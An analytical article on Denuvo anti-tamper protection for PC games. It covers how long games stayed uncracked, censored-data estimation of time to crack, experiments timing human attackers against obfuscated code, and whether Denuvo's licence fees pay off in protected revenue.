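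The full crack of *Phantom Blade Zero* came in November, after Denuvo had taken voices38 to court. Lenta.ru's *Хакер взломал защиту Denuvo в Phantom Blade Zero* (2026) says the protection lasted about three weeks, apparently counting from 4 November, the date of the version voices38 worked on. The table counts from the game's release, which gives 25 days. That is slightly less than *Pragmata* took and clearly less than *Requiem*, which suggests voices38 was getting faster with new games, but four or five cracks are too few to be sure of a trend.

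ARTIFACT has since bypassed *Dragon Quest Monsters: The Withered World* on its release day too, according to PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взлом Denuvo для Dragon Quest Monsters*. No single-player release of late 2026 has become known for resisting both methods the way *Just Cause 3* once did. This is weak evidence that none has resisted them, because games sites report new cracks but seldom write about games that are still protected.

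### Counting the games that nobody cracked

The table lists only games that were eventually cracked. For most of Denuvo's history there were also many uncracked games, and any fair measure of the protection has to include them. Each is what statisticians call a censored observation, because we know only that its time to crack is longer than the time it has been on sale. In January 2016, for instance, *Just Cause 3* had been out for five weeks without being cracked, and it might have lasted another day or another year.

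When a publisher removes Denuvo from a game that nobody has cracked, we know only the minimum time the protection would have lasted. DSOGaming lists about thirty games from which publishers have removed Denuvo. *Final Fantasy XVI*, for example, came out on PC in September 2024, and Square Enix removed Denuvo in March 2025. Unless somebody had cracked the game by then, its entry should read "at least six months". Entering six months as its time to crack would wrongly imply that Denuvo had failed, and leaving the game out would discard half a year of successful protection.

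Suppose someone tracks ten games for more than 20 weeks after release. Crackers break four, in weeks 1, 3, 6 and 20. Those four lasted an average of (1 + 3 + 6 + 20) ÷ 4 = 7.5 weeks, so a publisher who saw only that number would expect less than two months of protection. But the other six games are still uncracked after week 20. Even if crackers broke all six immediately afterwards, the average for all ten would be (30 + 6 × 20) ÷ 10 = 15 weeks, twice the first figure. The true average is higher, but nobody can calculate it yet.

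The usual solution is to give up on the average and estimate what share of games is still uncracked after each week. In the example one can simply count them, since every game stayed under observation. Counting no longer works when some games drop out early. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method for such cases in 1958, and medical researchers use it for patients who leave a trial before it ends. At each crack, one takes the number of games still under observation just before it, *n*, and the number cracked at that moment, *d*. The share that gets through is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimate for any time *t*:

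S(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all cracks up to time *t*

Now let the publishers of two of the six uncracked games remove Denuvo, one in week 4 and the other in week 10.

| Week | Event | Games under observation just before | Share that gets through | Estimated share uncracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crack | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | Crack | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 4 | Denuvo removed | 8 | – | 80% |
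| 6 | Crack | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 10 | Denuvo removed | 6 | – | 69% |
| 20 | Crack | 5 | 4/5 | 55% |

A removal does not lower the estimate, but it leaves fewer games under observation, so the next crack lowers it by more. Excluding the two removed games would leave four of eight uncracked, or 50%. Assuming that both would have stayed uncracked to the end would give 60%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 55% counts each game for as long as it was at risk.

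A publisher can also look up the share of games still uncracked at the week that matters to it. In this example, about 69% are still uncracked after twelve weeks. Half the games had not been cracked when observation ended, so the median time to crack is longer than 20 weeks.

The method assumes that games that drop out were as likely to be cracked as those that remain, which is doubtful for Denuvo. If publishers mostly remove it from games that have stopped selling, and crackers have lost interest in the same games, the removals take out the safest games and the estimate is too low. The estimate would be too high if publishers tended to remove Denuvo when they expected a crack soon. Removal after a crack is not a problem, because the time to crack is already known.

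Averaging old and new games together is a bigger problem. The hypervisor bypass reached nearly every protected game within about five months. When it did, *Persona 5 Royal* had been out for 38 months and *Requiem* for an hour. By May 2026 almost every protected game had a bypass date, so anyone could have calculated a complete average. For these two games the average is 19 months, which would have been useless to a publisher with a new release. *Persona 5 Royal* lasted as long as it did because the method did not exist before December 2025, and that does not help a game released afterwards.

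It is therefore better to draw a separate curve for each release period, with one version for cracks and another for bypasses. A publisher deciding on Denuvo in December 2026 can learn little from games released in 2022, or from the 180-day average that Denuvo was advertising in 2023. If the company left out games that were still uncracked, that average understated how long the protection lasted at the time. Whether or not it left them out, the average would have been far too optimistic for the spring of 2026.

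### What makes the interval long or short

When crackers break a whole version of Denuvo, games of different ages lose their protection at about the same time. In August 2016 CPY cracked both *Inside*, which was six weeks old, and *Rise of the Tomb Raider*, which was more than six months old. A game's age evidently mattered less than its version of Denuvo. A new version can restore the delay for the next releases, and much of the contest before 2020 followed this cycle. Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* (2018) describes Voksi cracking one version after another, up to one numbered 4.9++, out of what he openly called a personal grudge.

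According to Techdirt, Voksi was doing much, if not most, of the Denuvo cracking at the time. Bulgarian police confiscated his computers that month, and on 25 July 2018 the website of his group, Revolt, began redirecting visitors to the country's interior ministry, as PCGamesInsider.biz's *Piracy group Revolt taken offline as Denuvo sues its leader Voksi* reported. Other crackers broke *Hitman 2* before its release that November and several more games within a week early the next year. Enough capable crackers remained in 2018 that one arrest made little visible difference. Between 2020 and 2025, so few were left that losing one could have stopped the supply of cracks entirely.

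That drought may have been due to better technology or to a lack of crackers. Both changed together, so the dates alone are not enough to separate the two causes. *Persona 3 Reload*, one of the games that voices38 cracked in September 2026, had been on sale since February 2024. Its publisher may have updated the protection in that time but is unlikely to have weakened it, so the game stayed protected until someone with the skill worked on it. This suggests that a good part of the long intervals came from a shortage of skilled crackers. Better technology may have caused part of that shortage, since fewer people can do a harder job.

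Much of a game's time to crack may be time before a cracker starts work on it. In October 2026 voices38 cracked *Atomfall*, a year and a half after its release, and a month later cracked *Phantom Blade Zero*, 25 days after its release. *Atomfall* is unlikely to have needed twenty times as much work. TechSpot reported that voices38 had told followers earlier in the year of a plan to concentrate on recent releases. *Phantom Blade Zero* was also popular, with a peak of more than 833,000 simultaneous players on Steam. Voices38 also said that the developers of *Phantom Blade Zero* had used only Denuvo and Steam's own DRM, without the further protection that Capcom sometimes adds.

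Crack dates also depend on when one person, Voices38, takes breaks. Sobiraj (2026), in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*, notes that the five cracks of early September came after three weeks without any. According to PlayGround.ru, Voices38 said they had spent a longer absence that autumn improving their tools. A game released during such a pause stays uncracked for some extra weeks for reasons unrelated to Denuvo's engineering.

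Sobiraj expects that most of the cracking is still done by hand, even with the tools, and calls a program that could do the whole job totally unrealistic. Voices38 adapts the tools to different generations of Denuvo and apparently tests cracks on various computers bought with donations. If Sobiraj is right, the number of cracks still depends on how many hours a few people are willing to put in.

The number of people able to crack Denuvo was growing by the end of 2026. Notebookcheck wrote that pirates had relied almost exclusively on voices38 before 0xZeOn returned in September. 0xZeOn used to repair faults in Empress's cracks, and in 2025 released an unfinished crack of the *Dead Space* remake before working on hypervisors for a while. Later in September, the group RUNE released a version of *Assassin's Creed Mirage* without Denuvo or VMProtect. Kicevski (2026), in *Assassin's Creed Mirage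 Crack Removes Denuvo and VMProtect*, describes it as a proof of concept. Players gained little from the release because voices38 had already cracked an edition of the game in March, but it suggests that a second group had learned how to remove Denuvo. With three crackers at work, games wait less time to be cracked even if each cracker is no faster.

It is less clear how much a game's appeal matters. Pirates seem to have left the less attractive titles until last. The final 52 included EA's *Madden* American football series and a *Demon Slayer* board game, and FitGirl expected that soon only "some obscure titles with additional protection" would remain. But heise online's *Games* reports a study in which more expensive or better-rated games were not cracked faster than others. Both findings could be true if pirates' preferences have little to do with price and reviews, or if popular games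 were cracked sooner only once a quick method existed.

### What community trackers can show

Almost all of these dates come from hobbyists who follow piracy. Crackers want recognition and publish their work with a text file naming the game and version, so CrackWatch's members are unlikely to miss an important release. Their records of whether and when a crack became public are probably as good as anything Denuvo has.

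The lists are less reliable about what happened to each game. In spring 2026 they showed zero uncracked single-player games, but they counted bypasses as cracks. *Star Wars Outlaws* and *Persona 3 Reload* had only been bypassed by then and were not cracked until September. The Tom's Hardware headline *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* also uses "cracked" for both. Around the same time, the publisher 2K Games reportedly added a regular online check to several games, and the bypass could not pass it. A list that records only the first break still shows such games as broken even if their protection starts working again.

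Some entries in such lists are not defeats of Denuvo. Sobiraj points out that RUNE released *Dragon's Dogma 2*, *007 First Light* and *Dragon Quest VII Reimagined* in the summer of 2026, shortly after their publishers had removed Denuvo. RUNE therefore had far less to do than voices38. When measuring time to crack, these games should count as censored, unless somebody had cracked them earlier. Counting *Rage 2* as a crack would be a similar mistake. *Far Cry 5* raises a different problem, because CPY had cracked it eight years before several sites reported 0xZeOn's version as a new blow to Denuvo in September 2026.

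Counts of voices38's cracks disagree. The headline of PlayGround.ru's article on FitGirl's tally gives 33 games between 14 October 2025 and 4 August 2026, but the article's summary gives 39. Denuvo's complaint in September listed 26, perhaps because its lawyers chose the cases they could document best. The headline also gives an average "time to crack" of nine to ten days. This is almost certainly the average gap between one crack and the next, since 33 games in 294 days is about one every nine days. It would be a badly misleading estimate of how long a new game stays protected, because *Requiem* lasted six weeks and *Outlaws* two years.

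A game may also have been cracked before the public date, since small private groups may already have been playing it. The date doesn't show how well the crack works, either. One of voices38's tools made *Anno 1800* crash on some computers, and those players had to wait past the listed date for a repaired version.

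## What experiments on attackers show about delay

Crack dates show how long protected games went uncracked, but not how much work the protection added, because months may pass before a cracker starts on a game. Researchers have tried to measure that work by timing people as they attack protected programs.

Most of these researchers want to delay the attacker until the attack is no longer profitable, but a long enough delay can also make the attacker's work obsolete. *Empirical assessment of the code comprehension effort needed to attack programs* (Regano, Canavese and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new version of the software may come out and force the attacker almost to start over. That helps less with a game, since pirates can keep playing the old version. Malware is a closer match to Denuvo's launch window. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser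 and colleagues, 2024) explains that malware writers also obfuscate their code, to delay detection until the malware has earned enough money. After that, they lose little if somebody breaks the protection.

### Students against obfuscated code

*A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments with 74 students from four universities. The students attacked two small Java programs, a racing game and a chat client, each a little over 1,000 lines long. For each program, they answered two questions about how the code worked and then tried to make two changes that a cheater might want, such as giving the car fuel that never runs out.

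The experiments tested two kinds of obfuscation. Renaming replaces meaningful names in the code, such as "fuel", with random ones. Opaque predicates are conditions that always come out the same way, although this is hard to tell from reading them. The real code goes on the branch that always runs and junk code goes on the other, so a reader has to work out both. In three of the experiments, each student attacked two programs, one obfuscated and one not. The table gives their results for each kind of obfuscation.

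| Students and obfuscation | Correct changes, plain code | Correct changes, obfuscated code | Mean time per correct change, plain and obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 master's students, renaming | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 11.4 and 14.8 minutes |
| 22 doctoral students, renaming | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 | 4.5 and 9.9 minutes |
| 16 master's students, opaque predicates | 21 of 32 | 22 of 28 | 5.6 and 8.6 minutes |

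Renaming made both groups fail more often, and the doctoral students who succeeded took about twice as long. The master's students took three minutes longer, but that difference could be chance. Opaque predicates increased the time by about half but did not reduce the number of correct changes. Ceccato and colleagues had not expected renaming, the simpler technique, to do better. Their explanation is that an attacker who runs the program can see which branches execute and ignore the rest, whereas meaningless names make it hard to find the right place in the code.

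Skill made a large difference. In a fifth experiment, 13 undergraduates worked only on obfuscated code and made two correct changes in 38 attempts.

In *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, Viticchié, Regano and colleagues (2016) tested a method that packs several variables into one large number, so that a reader cannot tell which value is which. They recruited 15 students and discarded the results of one. Finding the winning numbers hidden in a lottery program took an average of 6.5 minutes in the plain version and 56 in the obfuscated one. A harder task on a second program took 30 minutes without obfuscation and 95 with it. These averages include failed attempts, and only one of seven students solved the harder task with obfuscation, compared with three of seven without it. Viticchié and colleagues calculate that obfuscation cut the number of successful attacks per unit of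 time to about a sixth, though this figure is rough because the sample was so small.

In the largest and most recent of these experiments, Regano and colleagues asked 152 master's students to find and repair a bug in small C programs, with 70 minutes for each obfuscated program. The obfuscation cut the code into blocks and hid the order in which they run. Combining two variants of this method reduced the odds of success (successes per failure) by a factor of up to 5.4 compared with using one variant alone. But the students who succeeded took only about six minutes (14%) longer. That difference is on the border of statistical significance, and Regano and colleagues call it significant in their results but not in their conclusion. They infer that more complex code mainly prevents some people from succeeding and has little effect on the speed of those who do.

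The time limit may explain part of this result. Most students who failed worked until their 70 minutes were up, and the analysis of times left them out. If the second layer would have raised a student's time from 60 minutes to 80, that student was dropped from the average instead of raising it. Leaving out unfinished attempts makes the delay look shorter than it was, which is the same censoring problem as with uncracked games. The size of the error is unknown, because some of these students might have needed ten more minutes and others might never have finished.

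### Why complexity scores are a poor substitute

Experiments with people are expensive, so researchers often compute a score from the code instead. In 1997 Collberg, Thomborson and Low proposed measuring how much an obfuscation confuses a human reader by comparing the program's complexity before and after:

potency = complexity of the obfuscated program ÷ complexity of the original

Length is one of the simplest measures of complexity. Opaque predicates lengthened Ceccato and colleagues' racing game from 1,215 lines to 3,783, which gives a potency of about 3.1. Renaming left the length unchanged, so its potency is 1, the same as no protection. The students' results suggest instead that renaming hinders attackers more than opaque predicates do.

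Viticchié and colleagues wrote that there was no evidence of a significant correlation between complexity scores and actual delay. Regano and colleagues have since found a partial exception. In their experiment, code length predicted which students would succeed almost exactly as well as knowing which program and obfuscation each student had, but it did not predict how long successful students would take. Tic-tac-toe, the shortest of the three original programs, took 11 minutes longer than the arithmetic quiz. All the obfuscations in the experiment also made the code longer, so it did not cover techniques like renaming, which add difficulty without adding length.

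*A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* notes that a developer can also inflate such scores by adding code that any reader would recognise as useless. The paper adds that it is unclear what to score in compiled programs, since different analysis tools reconstruct the same program differently. A product that makes code five times as complex may therefore slow a cracker by far less than a factor of five, or by more.

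### Professionals at work

The European research project ASPIRE studied attackers much more like Denuvo's opponents. Three security companies, Nagravision, SafeNet and Gemalto, had professional penetration testers attack software that the project had protected. These testers, who break into products at the owner's request, worked either for the three companies or for outside firms. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* reports that the testers had to defeat the DRM of a media player, forge a valid key for a licence manager, and log in to a one-time-password system without valid credentials. The programs ranged from about 6,500 to about 340,000 lines of code. De Sutter and colleagues report that the study had six participants and lasted 30 days, with seven to nine protections on each program.

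This realistic experiment did not measure delay. The testers accepted little intrusion into their work and described it only in written reports, which did not include how long each activity took. Seven researchers read the reports independently and worked out how the testers had proceeded.

The testers first tried to find the small part of the program that mattered, for example by watching what the program read and wrote or by searching it for revealing text. They then guessed which protections they faced and checked the guess. The way an attack failed often gave them a clue. They kept estimating how much effort each possible route would take, and dropped routes that seemed to need too much.

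The attackers usually thought it would take too much effort to undo a protection by turning the obfuscated code back into readable code. They preferred to leave it in place and manipulate the running program, for instance by intercepting a call and returning a forged value. The pirates who built hypervisor bypasses for Denuvo made the same choice.

The protections slowed the testers down, but so did Android's limits on network access and file size, and existing tools that did not always work. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* mentions that someone had to adapt one analysis tool because it could not handle recordings larger than two gigabytes. Adapting a tool delays the first attacker, but once that person publishes the improved version, nobody else has to repeat the work.

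### What 571 papers tested

Experiments on attackers are rare. De Sutter and colleagues examined 571 papers on obfuscation and on analysing obfuscated code, and found that 20 (3.5%) included experiments on people. Only three experiments involved professional security experts, and only five papers described experiments that lasted at least one working day.

Many papers also used unrealistic programs. Of the 481 that named the software they tested, 182 used toy programs, such as a routine that sorts a list, and 129 used complex ones, such as browsers, databases or games. Of the 305 papers on legitimate software, 90 tested only toy programs. Another 40 papers, most of which presented new obfuscations as practical, used no test programs.

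De Sutter and colleagues also criticize researchers for reporting a protection's drawbacks, such as slower programs, much more often than its strength. Only seven of the papers they surveyed both introduced a technique and tested how an opponent might adapt to it, although adapting is most of what crackers do. Most researchers also cannot get the strongest commercial products, which, according to the survey, include those of Irdeto, Denuvo's owner. They use free or affordable tools instead, so their results apply to Denuvo only by analogy.

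In 2025 *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* proposed replacing four older criteria for judging protections (potency, resilience, stealth and cost) with eight: relevance, effectiveness, robustness, concealment, stubbornness, sensitivity, predictability and cost. One objection to the older set is that it considers how hard it is to restore readable code, when real attackers mostly work around the protection. Another is that it ignores how much a protection's strength can vary between programs, or even between versions of the same program. Both objections fit Denuvo's record. Regano and colleagues consider the framework promising but early and mainly theoretical.

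### Attackers with AI tools

Regano and colleagues did not let their students use AI, and they suggest testing attackers with AI tools as the natural next experiment. The earlier work they review is mixed. In 2024 Fang and colleagues got promising results when they asked language models to explain obfuscated code, while Ma and colleagues found that superficial changes to names easily disrupted the models' understanding. Models have improved a lot since then, so the second finding may no longer hold. Neither result shows how many hours a model saves an attacker.

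AI may shorten the delay from renaming in particular. Researchers used to regard renaming as irreversible because the original names are gone, but *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* points out that machine learning can now suggest useful new ones. If a tool labels a variable "petrol", an attacker does not need to know that it was once called "fuel". Renaming was the more effective technique in Ceccato and colleagues' experiments, but it may be among the first to lose its value.

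If Regano and colleagues are right that obfuscation mainly filters people out, AI could matter most by increasing the number of people who succeed. Denuvo has benefited from a shortage of capable crackers. It would lose some of that benefit if AI tools made moderately skilled people capable, even if the best crackers worked no faster.

### From one success to everybody's copy

The experiments mostly report averages, but a publisher needs to know about the fastest attacker, because every pirate can use the same crack. Ceccato and colleagues, who call this problem "break once run everywhere", therefore also compared the fastest students in each group. In one task, the fastest time among master's students was one minute with plain code and 25 minutes with renamed code. Among doctoral students, renaming doubled the average time for a correct change, but in four of eight tasks the fastest time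 with renamed code was no longer than with plain code.

The number of attackers matters as well. If each of *n* attackers independently has a probability *p* of cracking a game during its launch window, the chance that it stays uncracked is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If 20 people try and each has a 10% chance of success, the game has a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of getting through its launch window uncracked. If a second layer of protection cuts each person's odds by a factor of 5.4, as in Regano and colleagues' experiment, *p* falls to about 2% and the game's chance rises to 67%. With 200 people trying, however, the game's chance is only 2% even with the second layer. Experiments can estimate the effect on *p*, but *n*, the number of people trying, depends on how many skilled people care about the game. Real crackers also share what they learn, which makes the publisher's position worse than the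 formula suggests.

The delays measured in these experiments also can't be used to calculate how many weeks a technique would add to a real crack. The students were less skilled than crackers, which exaggerates the delay. But they worked on small programs with readable source code, while a cracker has to work on a huge game in machine code with several layers of protection, so the experiments may also understate the delay. A technique that doubles the time for a five-minute task might add a month to a crack, or nothing if the cracker finds a way around it.

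It is also uncertain how much protection delays an attacker who has already worked on a similar program. Ceccato and colleagues found that practice helped students much more with plain code than with obfuscated code, which would mean that Denuvo keeps most of its effect against experienced crackers. In Regano and colleagues' experiment, though, successful students were about seven minutes faster on their second obfuscated program than on their first, and some remarked that the code looked similar. Those students had only an afternoon's worth of practice, whereas a cracker like voices38 can build up experience and tools over dozens of games.

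## How much revenue a delay protects

To decide whether Denuvo is worth its fee, a publisher has to convert weeks of delay into money. Suppose that a game would earn *r*(*t*) in week *t* after release if nobody cracked it, that a crack appears at the start of week *T*, and that the crack takes away a share *d* of all revenue from then on. This share is the displacement, the sales lost because buyers take a pirated copy instead. The publisher loses

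loss = *d* × [*r*(*T*) + *r*(*T* + 1) + *r*(*T* + 2) + …]

The sum in brackets is the revenue still to come when the crack appears. Each week of delay removes one term from it, and the earliest terms are by far the largest.

If a crack cuts the revenue that follows it by 20% (*d* = 20%) and a quarter of the revenue comes after week six, a crack at that point costs 20% of 25%, or 5% of the total. For a game that would earn $50 million without a crack, that is $2.5 million. A crack on release day would have cost $10 million, so the six-week delay saves $7.5 million.

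If a game's weekly revenue halves every three weeks, a quarter of its total revenue is still to come after six weeks. Discounts and expansions make real sales less regular, but a smooth decline shows how quickly the value of further delay shrinks.

| Crack appears | Revenue still to come | Loss, share of total | Loss on a $50 million game |
|---|---|---|---|
| On release day | 100% | 20% | $10 million |
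| After 3 weeks | 50% | 10% | $5 million |
| After 6 weeks | 25% | 5% | $2.5 million |
| After 9 weeks | 12.5% | 2.5% | $1.25 million |
| After 12 weeks | 6.3% | 1.3% | $0.6 million |
| After 24 weeks | 0.4% | 0.1% | $0.04 million |

On this curve, the first week of protection saves about $2.1 million, the seventh about $0.5 million and the thirteenth about $0.13 million.

An average time to crack, such as the 180 days in Denuvo's advertising, is a poor guide to how much revenue Denuvo protects, because further delay adds almost nothing once a game has gone 180 days uncracked. If crackers break two games after 180 days each, Denuvo saves nearly the full 20% of revenue on both. If they break one on release day and the other after 360 days, the average is still 180 days, but Denuvo saves nothing on the first game and 20% on the second.

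### Volckmann's 86 games

The percentages in the example match the results of *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (*Entertainment Computing*, 2025; online 2024) by William Volckmann, an economist and mathematician at the University of North Carolina's Institute for Private Capital. He analysed 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), he estimates that a game cracked in its release week earns about 20% less in total than it would have uncracked. The estimated loss falls to 5% if the crack comes after six weeks and to almost zero after twelve.

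Nobody can observe what a cracked game would have earned without the crack, so Volckmann compared cracked games with similar games that were still uncracked. As an invented example, suppose two games each attract 1,000 buyers in their third week, and somebody then cracks one of them. In the fourth week, the uncracked game attracts 800 buyers and the cracked one attracts 640. If the cracked game would otherwise have declined like the other, it lost 160 of 800 buyers, or 20%, to the crack.

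The comparison fails if crackers' choice of targets is related to sales. For example, they might first crack heavily advertised games, whose sales fall steeply after launch even without a crack. The comparison would then overstate how much the crack reduced sales. In Volckmann's study, price and ratings did not predict an early crack. According to TechSpot, popularity, genre and gameplay mechanics did not seem to either, so he treated the timing as random.

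What is known about crackers partly supports this assumption. When a game was cracked depended largely on its version of Denuvo and on when a handful of people happened to be working, neither of which has much to do with how well a game sells. But with only 86 games, a real pattern could easily go unnoticed. TechSpot also describes the timing as seemingly random only for games that interested piracy groups, and that interest is unlikely to be random.

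The release date could also distort the result. Crackers broke new games within a day in the autumn of 2017 but needed far longer after 2020, so a comparison across those years could pick up other changes in the market for PC games. Some publishers, such as Ubisoft, also added more layers of protection on top of Denuvo. If they did so mainly for games they expected to sell well for a long time, those games would have stayed uncracked for longer and also sold better for reasons unrelated to piracy.

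Volckmann also did not have the publishers' sales figures. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, he used Steam user reviews and player counts as stand-ins. These are reasonable measures because people playing cracked copies normally do not appear in either, but they count people rather than revenue. A buyer who waits for a half-price sale counts as much as one who pays full price in the first week. Players who follow games closely may also be more likely both to write reviews and to know where to find a crack. If so, a crack removes a larger share of reviews than of sales, and the true loss is below 20%.

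Slashdot also reports an average revenue loss of 19% when a game's protection is cracked. This is probably close to the model's *d*, the share of later sales lost to a crack. If *d* stays near 19% throughout a game's life, the estimates for weeks six and twelve imply that about a quarter of revenue is still to come at week six and hardly any at week twelve.

Some games, however, sell for years. If a game still had 40% of its revenue to come after twelve weeks, a constant *d* of 20% would mean a loss of 8%, which is not close to zero. Either few games in the sample had such long tails, or people who buy a game late seldom switch to a pirated copy. heise online gives the first explanation, that PC games earn so little after twelve weeks that a crack makes practically no difference. The second is also plausible, because a late buyer has already had months to download a crack and often pays a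 reduced price. Volckmann's average may not apply to a publisher whose games sell steadily for years.

Volckmann also estimated that Denuvo had saved a mean of 15% of total revenue and a median of 20%, according to the abstract quoted in Mui's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds*. heise online presents the same two figures as revenue lost in the first twelve weeks, which is a different quantity. In the model, Denuvo saves *d* times the revenue earned before the crack, so with a *d* of about 20% it can save at most about 20%. A median at that maximum means that at least half the games earned nearly all their revenue before anybody cracked them. The mean of 15% implies that cracks cost the average game only about 5%. Both figures come from a period when Denuvo usually delayed cracks as its makers promised.

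### What the licence costs

Denuvo does not publish its prices. The best evidence is in documents stolen from Crytek, the developer of the *Crysis* shooters, and released by a ransomware gang called Egregor in October 2020. According to TechSpot, one appears to be a contract for remastered versions of two *Crysis* games, signed by Blaukovitsch for Denuvo and by Crytek's chief executive, Avni Yerli. Neither company is known to have confirmed it. Several sites reported the same terms, but they relied on the same leak.

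For each game, Crytek was to pay €140,000, in amounts of €60,000 and €80,000, for anti-tamper protection and "unique encryption" during the first twelve months on sale. After that it could extend the protection for €2,000 a month. Crytek would also pay €10,000 for each additional platform and €0.40 for each first activation on WeGame, a Chinese store. DSOGaming notes that the fee also covered Denuvo's searches for pirated copies and its help finding functions in the game where protection would not hurt performance.

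Crytek would owe another €60,000 if a game sold well. Mui, in *Leaked Crytek Documents Confirm Crysis 2 Remastered and Cost of Denuvo DRM*, and DSOGaming write that the fee applied to games with more than 500,000 activations in 30 days. TechSpot writes that Crytek had 30 days to pay after total sales passed 500,000. TechSpot's version is more likely because it quotes the contract as counting "cumulative" activations.

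Denuvo pays for itself when the revenue it saves exceeds the fee. For a fee *F* and a game that would earn *R* without a crack, the condition is

*R* > *F* ÷ (*d* × share of revenue earned before the crack)

If *d* is 20% and protection lasts six weeks, it saves 20% of 75%, or 15% of revenue. The game then has to earn €140,000 ÷ 0.15, or about €930,000. The next table also assumes that revenue halves every three weeks.

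| Denuvo holds for | Revenue saved | Break-even revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4.1% | €3.4 million |
| 2 weeks | 7.4% | €1.9 million |
| 6 weeks | 15% | €0.93 million |
| 12 weeks | 18.8% | €0.75 million |

These figures assume the publisher keeps everything customers spend. If a store takes 30% of each sale, the break-even point for a six-week delay rises to about €1.3 million. If Volckmann's estimate is also twice the true displacement, the break-even point doubles to about €2.7 million. Neither correction matters much for a blockbuster. For a game that would earn €50 million, a six-week delay saves €7.5 million, and the fee is about €200,000, including the surcharge for high sales.

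The publisher has to pay before it knows how long the protection will last. Suppose crackers will break the game either on release day or six weeks later. The blockbuster's publisher should pay if the chance of six weeks' protection is better than 200,000 ÷ 7.5 million, or about 3%. For a game that would earn €2 million, six weeks are worth €300,000, and the chance has to be at least 47%. A run of quick cracks should therefore drive away small publishers long before large ones.

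Denuvo may charge small publishers less. Mui also reproduces a 2016 price list from an older Reddit discussion, which is weaker evidence than the Crytek contract. The list gives €100,000 for a game expected to sell more than 500,000 copies on PC, €50,000 for a smaller one and €10,000 for an independent game with sales below 100,000. A developer could instead pay €2,500 for setup and €0.15 per copy. The per-copy fee is half a percent of the price of a €30 game, so the protection would not have to prevent much piracy to be worth it.

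Extending the licence costs €2,000 a month, so at a *d* of 20%, a game needs to earn only €10,000 a month to justify it. But if late buyers seldom turn to piracy, as Volckmann's estimates may imply, *d* is much lower by then and the €2,000 could be wasted. Volckmann saw little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months.

### Compared with no protection at all

Mui writes in an article on Volckmann's study that a game also loses 20% if it launches without any protection. That claim is not in the study's abstract. All 86 games had Denuvo, so the study compared games on which it had been cracked with games on which it had not yet been cracked.

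The extra step is somewhat reasonable. Before Denuvo, crackers broke the DRM on PC games on release day, and a Denuvo game cracked in its first week is about as exposed to piracy as those games were. But the cracked game still has any disadvantages that come with Denuvo. Some people refuse to buy protected games, and others give them lower ratings. Both the cracked and uncracked games in the sample had already lost these customers, so comparing the two groups cannot measure that loss.

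For large games, this hidden cost could easily exceed the licence fee. If Denuvo deters 1% of the buyers of a game that would earn €50 million, the publisher loses €500,000, more than twice the fee. Denuvo is then worth buying only if the chance of six weeks' protection is above 9%, rather than 3%. Six weeks of protection would still save more revenue than the lost buyers would have brought in, unless Denuvo deterred almost 15% of the game's buyers.

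CD Projekt, which makes the *Witcher* games, believes it does better without such protection. Its joint chief executive, Marcin Iwiński, said in PC Gamer's *The state of PC piracy in 2016* (2016) that the company would sell without DRM as long as DRM caused customers any inconvenience. He pointed to players who had pirated a *Witcher* game and later bought one because they felt the company treated them fairly. The series had sold more than 20 million copies by then. A company can therefore prosper without DRM, but we can't tell from its sales how many copies CD Projekt would have sold with Denuvo. A better test would be to add Denuvo to some of a group of similar games, chosen at random, and compare revenue. No publisher is known to have tried this.

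### Pirated copies and lost sales

Publishers have often described piracy by how many people do it. In 2012 Yves Guillemot, the head of Ubisoft, said that only about 5 to 7% of PC players paid for their games. In 2013 the developers of *Game Dev Tycoon* reported that 93.6% of players had a pirated copy after the game's first day on sale. When PC Gamer asked about Guillemot's figure four years later, Chris Early, Ubisoft's vice president for digital publishing, said that research had found such rates for some popular games, but that the company had not meant that "those were all lost sales".

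Even the number of pirated copies is very uncertain. PC Gamer cites an estimate by Matt Ployhar of Intel that illegal downloads came to 17.6 million, or 14.6% of the worldwide PC games market. The research company Tru Optik counted 2.4 billion downloaded games in 2014, 136 times as many.

A large number of pirates and a modest loss of sales are compatible. Let *k* be the number of pirated copies for each copy sold. If piracy costs a publisher a share *d* of the sales it would otherwise have made, the number of sales lost for each pirated copy is

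*d* ÷ [*k* × (1 − *d*)]

Iwiński estimated that three to four copies of the *Witcher* games were pirated for each one sold, though he called this a "super rough crystal-ball-gazing estimation". At four pirated copies per sale (*k* = 4), a publisher loses 20% of its sales if 6 of every 100 pirates would otherwise have paid. At the rate in *Game Dev Tycoon*, nearly 15 pirated copies per sale, the same loss requires fewer than 2 in 100. Volckmann's 20% figure is therefore compatible with the claim by Denuvo's critics that nearly all pirates would never have bought the game.

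Some of the 6 may also buy the game later. A member of a piracy forum in Bulgaria told PC Gamer that a new game there cost about a third of a month's minimum wage, and that when he liked a pirated game he bought it in the next Steam sale. A publisher loses only part of the price on such a customer, and probably loses nothing on someone who cannot afford the game even at a discount. According to Tru Optik, though, the largest number of active pirates were in the United States, where few people face prices that high relative to their wages.

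The European Commission paid €360,000 for a much larger attempt to measure displacement, according to TorrentFreak's *EU Piracy Report Suppression Raises Questions Over Transparency*. The Commission did not release the finished study, and few people knew it existed until Julia Reda, a member of the European Parliament, obtained a copy in 2017. *Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU* (van der Ende, Poort and colleagues, 2015) surveyed nearly 30,000 internet users in Germany, the United Kingdom, Spain, France, Poland and Sweden about their legal and illegal use of music, films, books and games. For every 100 games that people downloaded or streamed illegally, the researchers estimated 24 additional legal transactions.

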